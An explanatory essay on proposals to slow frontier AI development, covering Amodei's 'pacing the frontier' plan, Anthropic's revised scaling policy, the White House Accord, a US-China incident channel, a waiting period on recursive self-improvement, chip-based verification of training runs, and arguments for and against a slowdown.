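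Amodei relies on rivals following a good example, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises the worry that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if Amodei is right, a rival can copy a testing procedure without losing its place in the race, but a long pause would put that place at risk.

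### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

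The bound explains the logic of the change, because a company with no lead delays nothing by pausing and loses revenue and influence. Amodei also argues in his essays that refusing to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian states, and that the race to the top works better for a company that is ahead.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. He also thinks a race to the top isn't worth joining if the "top" is still inadequate, because Anthropic speeds up the whole field by taking part.

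The condition makes sense for one company but fails if every company adopts it, because two companies that are level would both keep going even if each would prefer that both stopped. A company that pledged to pause whenever the other does would lose little if the other refused, and the pledge could produce a joint pause if the other agreed. Each company would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

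Anthropic has since slowed down a little anyway, postponing pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

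Under the bound, this delays the frontier by six weeks only if Anthropic is at least six weeks ahead. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also released two frontier models that month before pausing further general releases, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The absence of the postponed model will be noticeable only in 2027, if at all.

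### Three steps and the replies

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. The essay calls the goal "pacing the frontier" and links to an open letter of the same name, which can put pressure on companies but isn't binding on anyone.

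OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. The companies could still use those capabilities internally. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

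Rivals have more reason to believe a developer's promise to slow down if an outside evaluator can confirm it, though evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz says the companies have not delivered everything they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access turned out to be expensive and annoying.

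By early December no companies had announced a shared limit on pace. Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. But the US government doesn't want to help. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

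### A waiting period

In November Amodei proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

A two-week wait before using a new model will hardly slow Anthropic at present, because its staff can keep using the previous one. If the new model makes research a fifth faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait sets research back by two to three days and a 90-day wait by two to three weeks.

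The wait would matter much more if each model did most of the work of building the next. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the models worked. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a control rod does little until the reaction starts to run away.

But a 14-day wait at one company does not limit its rivals. The exemption for safety work could also be a loophole, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful for building other models. Someone with inside access would have to check what staff were using the new model for.

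### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of these measures.

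The Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the promises concerns the pace of development, so a company could keep them all while doubling its speed.

On 3 December officials and the companies set some deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by the same date. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine.

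The Accord could still help with a later slowdown. Its signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn these steps into law, and a limit on pace would be easier to enforce at companies that already had auditors.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that they gave no date for opening the channel and didn't specify which incidents would trigger its use or what information each side would share.

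A government can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Medicare case shows how much work remains, since even Australia, an American ally, waited twelve weeks to hear of the intrusion.

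Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). After the meeting, he said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

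Neither government has agreed to any slowdown. If the channel worked, it might still reduce risk by giving developers in both countries the same warnings.

Amodei wants the United States to pursue agreement with China while keeping its chip controls, but the controls complicate the talks. If they work, they lengthen the American lead and therefore the time that American companies could safely give up. But they also give China a reason to treat any proposed slowdown as a trap. Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's September call as a "Cold War playbook", and Washington tightened the controls again days before the Shenzhen meeting.

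### What inspectors would have to check

An enforceable agreement needs some way of counting chips, of detecting large training runs and of noticing better training methods.

Chips are the easiest part to track. Few plants can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start counting there, and the data centres that hold most of them are visible in satellite images. The present count is poor, though, because smugglers move chips in secret and outsiders can only roughly estimate a site's capacity.

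Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what developers are using them for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of every training run. An inspector could then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced each fingerprint.

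The sample can be small. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. The method fails if the run takes place at a site the inspector doesn't know about, so it depends on a complete count of chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. Some use security features built into AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment, so no government could rely on verification of large training runs today.

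Better methods are the hardest part of progress to restrict, because a new training method can be described in a few pages. If methods and compute each improve threefold a year, freezing compute would cut the combined yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, which is half the former rate on a logarithmic scale. Negotiators could try to compensate by lowering the permitted compute each year, but they would need to know how fast methods were improving.

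METR's work at Anthropic suggests that figure would be uncertain. Anthropic had invited METR in and given it unusual access, but METR could still give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A legal limit on the speed of progress would be hard to enforce with measurements this imprecise. Inspectors from a rival state would surely see less than METR did, since companies already withhold trade secrets from evaluators they chose themselves.

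### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI development delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A year's delay can mean that someone with such a disease dies before the cure arrives.

Whether a delay benefits society as a whole depends on how much safer it makes AI. Suppose people value a benefit 4% less for each year they have to wait, and AI has a 90% chance of going well and is worth nothing if it goes badly. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to at least 93.7%, and a six-week delay if it raises it to at least about 90.4%. If a bad outcome would also destroy what people already have, smaller improvements are enough.

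Whether a delay achieves that depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models. That is plausible, but a company with a large alignment team would be expected to say so, and fixing 18,000 security issues is not the same as solving alignment.

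Developers can also make up some of the delay after a pause in training, because they keep acquiring chips during it. If a developer's compute doubles every seven months, it will have about 1.8 times as much after a six-month pause. A limit on the chips developers can acquire avoids this problem.

An agreement to slow down gives an advantage to developers who don't join it. Partly for this reason, Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken this objection, at least for reasonable precautions. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about China rather than the benefits he expects from AI.

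A slowdown could also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan has pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out.

Under the Accord, six established companies already meet to set safety standards. A joint limit on pace would tend to preserve the current ranking of developers, which benefits whoever is ahead. Anthropic became a listed company in November, and its shareholders would benefit from that. Rules that apply only to frontier models would barely affect a video company, but they would raise the cost of becoming a frontier developer.

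An unrestrained race may concentrate power even more. If models start building their successors, a company with a lead of a few months could pull far ahead of everyone without approval from voters or courts. Legislators could limit the danger from officials by giving the speed limit an expiry date, so that a government would have to justify renewing it. But developers might then stockpile chips and wait for it to expire.
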